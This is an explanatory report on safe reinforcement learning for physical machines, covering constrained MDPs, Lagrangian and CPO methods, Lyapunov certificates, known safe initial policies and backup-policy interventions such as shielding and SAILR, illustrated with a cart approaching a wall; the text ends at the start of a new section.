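# Safe reinforcement learning without a known safe initial policy, a backup policy or an optimisation at every step

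## What does it mean to be safe while learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each moment the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. For a robot arm in a factory, the state might be the arm's joint angles and speeds, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might be a point for every part put in the right place. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's parameters to increase the total reward.

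The agent learns which actions are good by trying them, including some that look worse than the one it currently rates best. This is called exploration. In practice, the policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. A bad action does no harm in a simulator, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) credits simulators with most of the field's successes for that reason. For physical machines, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product, which can damage itself or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby, while it experiments.

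Finishing all the learning in simulation before switching the robot on is often the right choice. But Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that accurate simulators are rare for robots and road vehicles, so even a policy with plenty of simulated practice may have to go on learning in the real world. They therefore define safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy, not only the final one, to satisfy the constraints. They also rule out halting the run just before something goes wrong, which isn't possible for a car on a motorway.

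Some notation helps from here on. Textbooks such as Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy. The symbol γ stands for a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A standard agent tries to maximise its expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E means the average over all the randomness in the policy and in the surroundings. Together with the probabilities that govern how one state follows another, these ingredients make up a Markov decision process. The return contains nothing but reward, so a designer who cares about collisions has to put them into the problem somehow.

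### An average below a limit, or a limit at every step

The crudest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. This works poorly because nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty should be. Achiam and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ran in its circle and committed many violations, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

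A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps the two concerns apart. Each step now yields a cost c as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Ray and colleagues describe this as the de facto standard in constrained reinforcement learning and recommend it for safe exploration. The designer can state the tolerable amount of cost directly instead of guessing how to weigh people struck against parts assembled.

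The CMDP constraint limits the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit. Suppose a collision costs 1, a run ends at the first collision, the limit is 0.1, and we ignore discounting. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten then satisfies the constraint exactly, and an algorithm that returns it has met the designer's specification. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts the CMDP definition, explicitly warns that the limit does not apply to each individual trajectory. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with a cost distribution whose mean meets the limit while a large share of runs exceed it. They constrain a high quantile of the cost instead of the mean, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

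Averaging is sensible for some costs. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) mentions wear and tear on a robot's components. An afternoon of heavy use followed by one of light use may wear the components as much as two ordinary afternoons, but an afternoon without collisions does not make up for a collision the day before.

The stricter alternative attaches the constraint to the state itself. Take a function k(s) that is negative or zero when all is well and positive when something is wrong, and demand

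k(s) ≤ 0 at every step.

Under step-wise constraints, lower cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) gives this as the difference from cumulative constraints.

In principle, setting d to zero turns the CMDP into the strict version, because if no cost is ever negative and the expected total is zero, then every cost is zero with probability 1. But an agent that learns about danger only from the costs it has incurred has to incur some, so the limit of zero describes the policy one hopes to end up with, not how to get there unharmed.

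Papers differ in what the safety constraint covers and when it has to hold, and they combine these choices in different ways. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the averaged constraint to hold for every policy the agent executes during learning. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* applies the constraint at each step but allows violations during exploration and bounds how fast they accumulate. Safe exploration in the strict sense requires k(s) ≤ 0 at every step from the start of training.

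### Why constraining the update does not keep training safe

Most CMDP algorithms act on the policy as a whole. They let the agent gather a batch of experience, use it to estimate the current policy's reward and cost, and compute a better policy. They can therefore respond to anything that goes wrong during a batch only after the batch ends.

The Lagrangian method is the most popular of them. It turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch the algorithm nudges the policy towards a higher value of J(π) − λC(π), and then updates the weight:

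λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

with α a small learning rate. If the policy has cost too much, λ rises; if it has stayed under the limit, λ falls. At a settled solution the weight is just right, which cures the guesswork of the fixed penalty.

During training, however, the policy and λ have not yet settled. λ starts at zero, so nothing discourages violations at first, and it grows only after violations have happened. Stooke and colleagues recognised this update as integral control, a correction proportional to the accumulated past error, which tends to overshoot and oscillate. In their experiments, the cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart. They also note that the convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which means that training may produce a long run of violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Adding terms that respond to the present size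 and the trend of the violation damped the oscillations and cut violations sharply, but the controller still relies on costs it has already measured.

When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 on their simplest simulated robot, a point mass, the constraint held but the return could suffer badly. They add that the effect of a large initial weight may not last, because once the weight has decayed, the agent can learn a new skill that increases its incentive to violate the constraint faster than the weight can rise again. Something similar happened with the four-legged robot, which more or less kept to the constraint until it learned to run, at around iteration 350.

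Their own algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a fresh multiplier at every update. It looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that meet the limit in prediction and lie close to the current policy, within a "trust region" of size δ. Closeness matters because the predictions come from data that the old policy gathered. It also allows a guarantee. If the update succeeds in finding a policy that meets these conditions, the next policy's expected cost is at most

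d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected future cost relative to the old policy's. The guarantee is real and very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term comes to about 1,400 times ε.

CPO's implementation also departs from the theory in other ways. The update with the full guarantee needs a feasible starting policy, and its steps would be too small to be useful, so Achiam and colleagues used an approximation. The approximation sometimes produces a policy that breaks the constraint, in which case CPO switches to a recovery update that only reduces cost. In their simulations, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline showed spikes. But Ray and colleagues later found that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, a suite of 18 simulated environments.

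*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) counts constraint violations over 8,000 simulated training missions. In one training run, an unconstrained learner broke the constraints in 34.5% of missions, a Lagrangian learner in 11.5%, and CPO in 8.4%. Over the last 1,000 missions, the Lagrangian learner still broke them in 5.8% of missions and CPO in 4.4%. CPO also deferred in 63.4% of those late missions, against 1.3% for the unconstrained learner, so some of its lower violation rate may come from declining to act, and these counts do not settle how the methods rank. Both constrained methods broke the constraints much less often than the unconstrained learner, but still far too often for a machine that a single collision would destroy.

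CPO and its relatives solve a constrained optimisation problem once per batch. They optimise the policy's parameters subject to a constraint on an estimated average, and the agent then acts unchecked until the next update. This is easily confused with a kind of optimisation that will matter later, which other methods run at every time step, perhaps hundreds of times a second. In those methods, the agent proposes an action for its current state, and a solver finds the nearest action that satisfies the constraint before the agent acts. This can prevent a particular violation, whereas CPO's updates can only make violations less frequent.

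Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class constrained updates as soft-constraint methods and see their main advantage as needing no explicit model of the agent or its environment. This makes them a good choice where an unsafe action does no serious damage. But preventing the first violation requires some knowledge that the agent did not gain by violating a constraint.

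### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a straight track with a wall 10 m from the origin. The cart's position is x, its velocity towards the wall is v, and the constraint is k(s) = x − 10 ≤ 0. The cart comes in two versions.

In the velocity version, the agent sets the cart's speed directly, to any value between −1 and 1 m/s, and holds it for 0.1 s before choosing again. The cart has no inertia, so it can stop at will. At x = 9.95 m, it can advance at most 0.05 m in the next step, so speeds from −1 to 0.5 m/s are safe and any higher speed takes it through the wall. At x = 9.9 m or less, the whole range is safe.

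In the acceleration version the agent controls the motor and the brakes, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 4 m/s². A cart moving at speed v therefore needs at least v²/(2 × 4) metres to stop. At 2 m/s this is 0.5 m, so a cart at 9.5 m, half a metre from the wall, stops just in time if it brakes fully at once. At 2.2 m/s the stopping distance is 0.605 m. A cart at 9.5 m with this speed still satisfies the constraint, but no action can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after about 0.32 s at roughly 0.9 m/s.

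A system can meet its constraint now and still be unable to keep meeting it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls such states "irrecoverable". *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that a robot's orientation and the motion of other objects, like its speed, can make a collision unavoidable even when the space in front of it is clear.

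Three definitions make this precise. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, here all those with x ≤ 10. (Usage varies. Hobbs and colleagues call this the constraint set and keep "safe set" for something smaller.) A control invariant set is a set of states from each of which some allowed action keeps the system inside the set. For the velocity version the safe set is itself control invariant, since the cart can always stand still. For the acceleration version it is not, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows the repair on an equivalent system: add the stopping distance to the position. For a cart moving towards the wall the condition becomes

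x + v²/8 ≤ 10,

and full braking never breaks it.

A state's safe action set contains the actions after which the system can still be kept safe indefinitely. If the agent in the acceleration version also chooses an action every 0.1 s, the only safe action at 9.5 m and 2 m/s is full braking. At 9.5 m and 1.8 m/s, any braking between about 1.78 and 4 m/s² leaves the cart able to stop in time. At 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s, the safe action set is empty.

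### Why one safe action leads to the next

Almost everything later in this report depends on a short argument from these definitions. Suppose the system starts in a control invariant set that lies inside the safe set. By definition, at least one action is available from every state in the set that keeps the system there. If the agent always takes such an action, then by induction the system stays in the set and the constraint holds at every step. Krasowski and colleagues state this as the first proposition of their framework. Yang and colleagues build the same property into what they call a feasible zone, a set of state–action pairs that exploration cannot leave.

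The guarantee holds whichever safe action the agent takes, even if it chooses at random or follows an untrained network. The idea is attractive for learning because safety does not depend on how good the policy is, so the guarantee is the same throughout training.

Staying safe while learning depends on starting inside the safe set and being able to tell which actions are safe, which requires some prediction of what each action will do. If the prediction is uncertain, an action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies inside the set, so there are fewer actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues allow a safety check to reject actions that are in fact safe, but never to accept one that is unsafe. Yang and colleagues even say that safe exploration is almost impossible without prior knowledge of the environment, because the agent could learn that a transition is unsafe only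 by making it.

Methods differ in the form this knowledge takes, but three requirements are common. Many methods start from an initial policy that the designer knows satisfies the constraints, and expand the range of behaviour from there. Others rely on a backup policy, such as braking hard, that takes control when the agent's own choice would be unsafe. A third group solves a constrained optimisation at each time step to correct the proposed action. All three require more than the existence of a safe policy. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* assumes only that an unknown safe policy exists from the initial state, but its method violates constraints during exploration as a result.

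Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, claim that their method, ATACOM, needs no known safe initial policy, backup policy or optimisation at every step. It remaps the agent's actions so that every action the agent can pick translates into a safe motion, and they report using it to fine-tune a policy on a real robot playing air hockey. The method does require a model of the robot's dynamics and constraint functions that someone has written down in advance. Liu and colleagues treat constructing constraints that account for the future and finding actions that respect them as separate problems, and concentrate on the second. The velocity-controlled cart can use x ≤ 10 as its constraint without modification, but for the cart with weak brakes, someone still has to supply the stopping distance.

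## Why do many methods start from a policy known to be safe?

An agent that does not know how its machine behaves has to run the machine to find out, and the first run needs a policy. If the designer can supply one that satisfies the constraints, the agent can collect its first data without causing harm. These data narrow down how the machine might behave, and some policies that looked too risky before prove safe under every remaining possibility. The agent can run those next and collect data that the first policy would never have produced, which again expands the set of policies known to be safe.

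The cart with weak brakes can go through one round of this. Its brakes can decelerate it at 4 m/s², but suppose the designer knows only that they can manage at least 1 m/s². At 2 m/s the cart might need 2 m to stop, so it has to start braking by the 8 m mark. A policy that always brakes this early is safe for any brakes the designer considers possible. On its first full stop, the cart needs only 0.5 m, so it stops well short of the wall. If measurements from that stop are precise enough to show that the brakes can manage at least 3.5 m/s², the cart can then travel at 2 m/s until about the 9.43 m mark before braking.

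The inference holds only if the brakes work as well at 9.4 m as they do at 8 m. Every method in this family assumes something similar, usually that small changes in state or action have small effects. Without such an assumption, the agent could learn nothing from harmless data about places it has not visited. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls the starting collection of policies an initial safe seed.

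### Growing a region of attraction

Some machines fail by losing their balance. A controller can usually correct a small wobble but not a large one. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states where the system, following that policy, stays within the set and eventually settles at a goal state, such as standing upright. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) showed how to map such a region through experiments that, with high probability, never leave it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, also let the policy change during this process, so that the region itself can grow.

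Their main tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state s a number V(s) that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is a good candidate. Suppose that one step under the policy lowers V at every state where V is at most some level ℓ, apart from the goal itself. The system can then never leave this set of states, because V would have to rise above ℓ, and it eventually reaches the goal. This replaces a question about the whole future with an inequality about the next step:

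V(next state) < V(s) whenever 0 < V(s) ≤ ℓ.

The agent does not know exactly what the next state will be. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from an approximate model of the system and learn its errors with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives, for any state and action, both a prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and large far from them. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth lies everywhere within a known multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. This gives an upper bound U(s, a) on the value of V after taking action a in state s. Since no computer can check infinitely many states, they check a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and require

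U(s, π(s)) < V(s) − Lτ

at each grid point. The constant L limits how quickly the change in V can differ between neighbouring states, so the extra margin Lτ covers the gaps in the grid.

The algorithm then repeats a cycle. It adjusts the policy to reduce the long-run cost, with a penalty for breaking the inequality, and finds the largest level ℓ for which the inequality holds at every grid point. The states up to that level form the certified region. Among the actions that are sure to keep the system inside this region, the algorithm picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain, drives the system to the state where that action is to be taken, and tries it. It then adds the measurement to the Gaussian process.

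The initial policy supplies the first certified region, where the method can safely take its first measurement. The policy only has to stabilise the system in a small neighbourhood of the goal. A designer can often derive it from the approximate model, since most such models are accurate near the goal and less accurate further away. Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that this policy is not safe to use elsewhere. Later policies replace it in bringing the system back whenever exploration reaches the edge of the region.

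For an idealised version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true one, and no chosen measurement takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an oracle that starts from the same safe set and knows, up to a small error, the effect of every action within its safe set.

In a simulated test of a practical version, a motor had to balance a pendulum but was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The approximate model understated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, the policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The theoretical error bounds were too cautious for efficient learning, so the experiment used two standard deviations instead. This weakens the guarantee,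 which then holds for each state separately rather than for all states jointly.

The grid is a bigger obstacle. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so 100 values for each make 10,000 grid points. A robot arm with six joints has twelve such numbers, and the same resolution would take 10²⁴ points. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm can bring the system to any state in the region that it selects for measurement. According to As and colleagues, this means the method needs a simulator and cannot learn online in the usual way.

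### Spending what a safe policy leaves over

A starting policy can also help a method satisfy a CMDP's constraint, which limits the expected total cost of a run. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) assumes a baseline policy that meets the limit d, and uses it to turn the single constraint on the whole run into a separate constraint for each state.

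Their Lyapunov function L(s) works like a budget for the cost still to come. It has to satisfy L(s₀) ≤ d at the initial state s₀, and a policy is admissible if at every state

c(s) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(s).

In words, the cost now plus the expected budget needed afterwards must not exceed the current budget. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), and therefore at most d.

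The baseline provides a suitable L. Its own expected future cost would satisfy the inequality, but would leave no room for a policy that takes more risk anywhere, so Chow and colleagues spread the unused part of the limit over the steps of the run. If the limit is 5 and the baseline has an expected cost of 2 over runs that average 30 steps, the 3 unused units come to 0.1 per step. They add this 0.1 to the cost of each step and define L(s) as the baseline's expected future cost with the addition. A new policy may then choose actions after which the expected budget is up to 0.1 higher than after the baseline's actions. This policy becomes the next baseline, and the procedure repeats.

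If the transition probabilities are known, every policy in this sequence meets the limit and none performs worse than the one before. However, the sequence may not reach the best safe policy. Chow and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their budget allows the best safe policy if the baseline is close enough to it, but this condition is hard to check without knowing that policy.

The method was tested on a 25 × 25 grid where an agent had to reach a goal and each step on an obstacle had a cost of 1. With known transition probabilities and the most cautious policy as the baseline, it stayed within the cost limit at every obstacle density tested, while the Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common. In other runs, the algorithm had to learn the dynamics from experience and started from a randomised policy to make the task harder. Once it had found a safe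 policy, later policies stayed safe. These runs support the claim that updates preserve safety, but they do not show that learning is safe from the first episode.

For continuous actions, the same group's *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, presented in 2020, uses each policy as the baseline for the next and adjusts either the network's parameters or its chosen action to respect the per-state constraints. CPO without its line search is a special case of this method. Because neural networks only approximate L, Chow and colleagues call the policies "near-safe" and acknowledge that the method no longer has a provable guarantee. In simulated navigation, all the algorithms they compared settled above the cost limit. They then ran one trained policy, without further learning, on a 150 kg Fetch robot, which covered 500 m of office corridors and avoided the people walking there.

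### Zero violation in theory

Theorists usually study learning in episodes, which are runs that start afresh. They want every policy the agent runs to satisfy the CMDP constraint. They also want the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the beginning, to grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average loss per episode tends to zero.

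Algorithms with both properties existed for problems with few enough states to list in a table. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extended them to linear CMDPs. In a linear CMDP, the state space can be very large, but a known list of m features describes each state–action pair, and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The agent knows the rewards and the safety scores but not the transitions. A policy is safe if its expected total safety score over an episode is at least a threshold b. The agent starts with a strictly safe policy, which is one whose expected total score is at least b + ξ, where ξ is a positive margin.

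The algorithm is easiest to follow in the version with a single step per episode. For each policy π, the data give an estimate of the score and an uncertainty bonus w(π), which shrinks as the agent collects relevant data. With high probability, the pessimistic score (the estimate minus w(π)) is no higher than the true score and at most 2w(π) below it. In each episode, the agent does one of two things:

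- If w is greater than ξ/2 for the known safe policy, it runs that policy and collects more data.
- Otherwise, it looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward (the estimate plus a bonus) among all those whose pessimistic score is at least b.

Pessimism about the score keeps every chosen policy safe, and optimism about the reward makes the agent try promising policies that it knows little about. But early on, the uncertainty can be so large that no policy passes the pessimistic test. The known safe policy's margin ξ solves this, because once w is at most ξ/2 for that policy, its pessimistic score is at least (b + ξ) − 2 × ξ/2 = b, so at least one policy always passes.

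In the full version, with H steps per episode, this optimisation is too hard to solve directly. Kitamura and colleagues use policies with an adjustable weight on safety and search for the smallest weight that passes the pessimistic test. The agent falls back on the known safe policy only if the largest weight fails. With high probability, the number of episodes in which this happens is at most of the order of

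m³H⁴ ln(KH/δ) / ξ².

The bound depends on the number of episodes K only through its logarithm, so the share of episodes in which the agent runs the safe policy shrinks toward zero as K grows, but halving the margin quadruples the bound. With ten features and ten steps, m³H⁴ alone is ten million. The bound describes how the need for the safe policy grows, but it is too large to be a practical estimate of how many episodes to set aside.

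In these results, "zero violation" means that the expected total cost stays within the limit, so accidents can still happen. The results also exclude the strictest case, where costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because no policy can stay strictly below that limit as the assumption of a strictly safe policy requires.

The assumption is still common. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe knowledge of a strictly safe policy and its costs as standard in work that requires zero violation throughout learning. Their method does not need the exact costs, because it can estimate them conservatively. Without a known safe policy, it incurs some violation, but the total stays bounded however long learning continues.

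### Improving on a cautious prior

These theoretical algorithms do not run on robots. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) aim for both a proof and a practical method, called SOOPER. The agent starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly, and a set of dynamics models consistent with what it knows. The prior policy is pessimistic, meaning it meets the cost limit under every model in the set.

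During an episode, the agent follows its current learning policy and keeps track of the cost so far. Before each action, it adds a cautious prediction of the future cost if it took this action and then followed the prior for the rest of the episode. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. If

cost so far + predicted future cost < d,

the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior chooses instead. This makes the prior a backup policy as well as a starting point, and it lets the agent enter situations that the prior alone would avoid, as long as the prior could still finish the episode within the limit.

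The learning policy trains on simulated episodes from the learned model. Each episode ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would go on to earn. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that widen its options. For a fixed number of episodes, the earlier ActSafe algorithm explores only to enlarge the safe set, and it pursues reward afterwards. Its performance during that exploration can be arbitrarily bad, whereas Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

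They also prove that every episode meets the CMDP constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known constants, Gaussian noise and correct uncertainty estimates. It also assumes that the prior's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal safe policy's from every state, including states the prior would never reach by itself. This is a strong assumption for a policy that comes from a simulator.

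In experiments on five simulated tasks, including ones from Safety Gym and a race car, priors were trained under altered dynamics, and the agents then learned under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, and its final performance was at least as good as that of every competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also kept to the limit when it controlled a simulated cart and pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when its prior came from 2 million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

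The most relevant test used a real remote-controlled car, steered 60 times a second, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended up with about twice the prior's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout training. This is good evidence that a mediocre safe policy can be enough to start learning on a real machine. However, the constraint was on cumulative cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work. The implementation also measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. This worked well in their tests, but the proof covers it only if the estimates are correct.

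### Where the first policy comes from

The easiest source of a safe initial policy is a controller that someone has already designed. For a car, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. For a system that needs balancing, an approximate model can be used to design a controller that works near the goal. Other possible sources are simulators and recorded demonstrations, which As and colleagues mention. Wendl and colleagues used both a simulator and recorded data.

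All of these ways of obtaining a safe initial policy require the designer to establish safety at an earlier stage. A policy trained in a simulator is safe on the machine only if the designer has correctly bounded the difference between the two. A policy trained on recorded data depends on what the recordings cover, and somebody had to operate the machine safely to make them. Running the policy to see whether it is safe would risk the harm it is meant to avoid, so the designer has to justify it by other means. This is much easier for a slow car in an empty yard than for a walking robot that cannot yet stand.

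A good starting policy can also leave the agent unable to find other safe policies. ActSafe adds a policy to its safe set only if it is close enough to one already in the set, and how close depends on how much of the cost limit the known policy leaves unused. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known safe set of states and needs no resets. The paper explains that safe policies generally form several separate groups. An agent that runs only safe policies may not discover a group if every path to it passes through unsafe ones. The paper's guarantee of sufficient exploration therefore covers only policies that a continuous path of safe policies connects to those already certified.

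A robot in front of a ditch is safe if it stands still or takes a running jump at 5 m/s, but at any speed in between it falls in. It therefore can't start from standing still and safely build up to the full jump by trying slightly faster ones. It might learn enough about its legs by practising on flat ground to certify the full jump without trying the slower ones, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

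An averaged constraint removes the gap. If the limit allows an expected 0.1 falls per run, the robot can stand still in nine runs out of ten and attempt the jump in the tenth, and it meets the limit even if every attempt fails. It can then raise the share of attempts as it learns which speeds work. Kitamura and colleagues use similar mixtures of the known safe policy and the best policy to prove that the algorithm finds good policies. A robot that must never fall cannot mix policies this way.

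## How does a backup policy protect an exploring agent?

A safe policy can also serve as a backup that takes over from another policy, as SOOPER's prior does when the predicted cost reaches the limit. The agent proposes an action, and a switching rule accepts it only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action. The backup can be useless for the task itself, as full braking is for a delivery cart.

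Full braking is the natural backup for the accelerating cart, whose brakes can slow it by 4 m/s². Suppose the cart is at 9.0 m, moving at 2 m/s towards the wall at 10 m, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. This would take the cart to 9.22 m and 2.4 m/s. Full braking from there would stop it at 9.22 + 2.4²/8 = 9.94 m, so the agent may take the action. The agent then proposes the same acceleration again, which would take the cart to 9.48 m and 2.8 m/s. Full braking from there would not stop it until 10.46 m, beyond the wall, so the backup brakes instead. After 0.1 s of braking, the cart is at 9.44 m and 2.0 m/s, and the agent can propose another action.

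The backup can safely take over at 9.22 m because the rule checked this before accepting the first acceleration. The backup can still keep the system safe after every accepted action, and for as long as it is in control. The states from which it can do this therefore form a control invariant set, and a system that starts in this set stays safe whatever the agent proposes.

The agent's freedom depends on the backup. If the designer's backup braked at only 2 m/s², it would need a full metre to stop from 2 m/s. The rule would then reject even coasting at that speed from 9.0 m, although the real brakes could easily stop the agent in time. The correction can also be much larger than necessary. At 9.22 m and 2.4 m/s, braking at about 2.9 m/s² would have been enough, but the backup brakes at 4 m/s². Methods of this kind perform action replacement, in which the new action is safe but need not resemble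 the one the agent proposed.

For the cart, a single inequality does the whole check. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, allow an acceleration a only if

2Bd > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, B the strongest braking and T the time until the next decision. The first acceleration above passes with 8 > 7.52, while the second fails because 6.24 is less than 9.92. A theorem prover established that any controller obeying the inequality avoids the obstacle for as long as it runs. The agent in their system sees only images, so an object detector, trained beforehand, supplies the positions, and d includes a deduction for the detector's error. If an action fails the check, the system picks one of the safe actions at random. It never reached an unsafe state in four simulated environments. The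 proof relies on the detector's error staying within its bound and on the model covering everything the surroundings can do.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) traces the idea of a backup policy to the Simplex architecture, a 1998 design for upgrading control systems safely while they run. Hans and co-authors applied it to reinforcement learning in 2008, with a rule that kept the agent to states where a safe backup exists. Alshiekh and co-authors introduced shielding in 2018. In this method, a program uses a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to compute in advance which actions to override. The model has to be pessimistic to be reliable, so shielding works best for well-understood surroundings or simple rules. Model predictive shielding instead checks the proposed action during operation, by simulating that action followed by the backup policy.

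### Intervening only when the backup is safer

If the dynamics are random, even a good backup fails occasionally, and the check has to compare probabilities. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed a method for this called SAILR. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability that the system ends up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on, with later failures discounted by γ. Let Q(s, μ) be the same probability if the backup μ also chooses the first action. The backup takes over if

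Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where η is a small threshold. The difference on the left is an advantage, the usual name in reinforcement learning for how much an action changes the expected outcome relative to a policy's own choice.

A simpler rule would intervene whenever Q(s, a) itself exceeds a limit, even if the backup is hardly safer than the agent's action. Suppose that, from the current state, the backup would fail 50% of the time and the agent's action would lead to failure 51% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the simpler rule would switch to the backup. With η = 0.02, SAILR lets the agent act, so the agent at least learns something.

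Comparing the two risks also means that the backup needs to be safe only from the starting states. The total risk of a run equals the backup's own risk from the start plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions taken. If no accepted action has an advantage above η, then with a correct Q,

risk during training ≤ risk of the backup + η/(1 − γ).

This holds for any agent, including an untrained one. The threshold η has to be very small, though, because with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 already allows an extra risk of 0.1. Errors that make Q too optimistic loosen the bound in the same way, so an error of 0.001 per step can add another 0.1.

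SAILR also changes the agent's training data. When the backup takes over, the machine keeps running, but the run is recorded as ending at the rejected action with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending a run this way is worse than continuing. The learning problem therefore has no separate cost and no Lagrange multiplier to tune, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Wagener and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common.

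As long as every state offers at least one action that passes the check, the best policy for this altered problem never triggers an intervention. The designer can then remove the backup after training. For a correct Q and η = 0, Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds on the learned policy when it acts alone:

- return lost ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε
- risk ≤ risk of the backup + ε

Here P is the discounted probability that the best policy would have triggered an intervention, and ε is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible in the altered problem. The first bound limits how much return can be lost because the backup is cautious. If the best behaviour passes through states that the backup forbids, the agent never learns it. With γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100, so this bound becomes uninformative once P reaches one half.

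The second bound is harder to use because it adds a shortfall in return to a probability. If a policy earns a return of 99 when the best earns 100, then ε = 1, and the bound allows the policy to fail with probability 1. The guarantee during training does not depend on ε, so it is much stronger than the guarantee for the policy on its own.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first was a point robot with a circling task like that of Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot, and its backup was to decelerate. The second was the half-cheetah, a running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On both, SAILR committed orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and two Lagrangian methods. After training, it earned more reward than they did on the point robot and did about as well as CPO on the half-cheetah. The advantage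 held when SAILR was given deliberately inaccurate models. However, the experiments replaced the plain failure cost with one that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe region, so the interventions were more cautious than the theory requires.

### What the agent learns from an action it did not take

At 9.22 m, the agent proposed to accelerate, but the cart braked. The learning algorithm needs a record of this step, and what that record contains affects what the agent learns.

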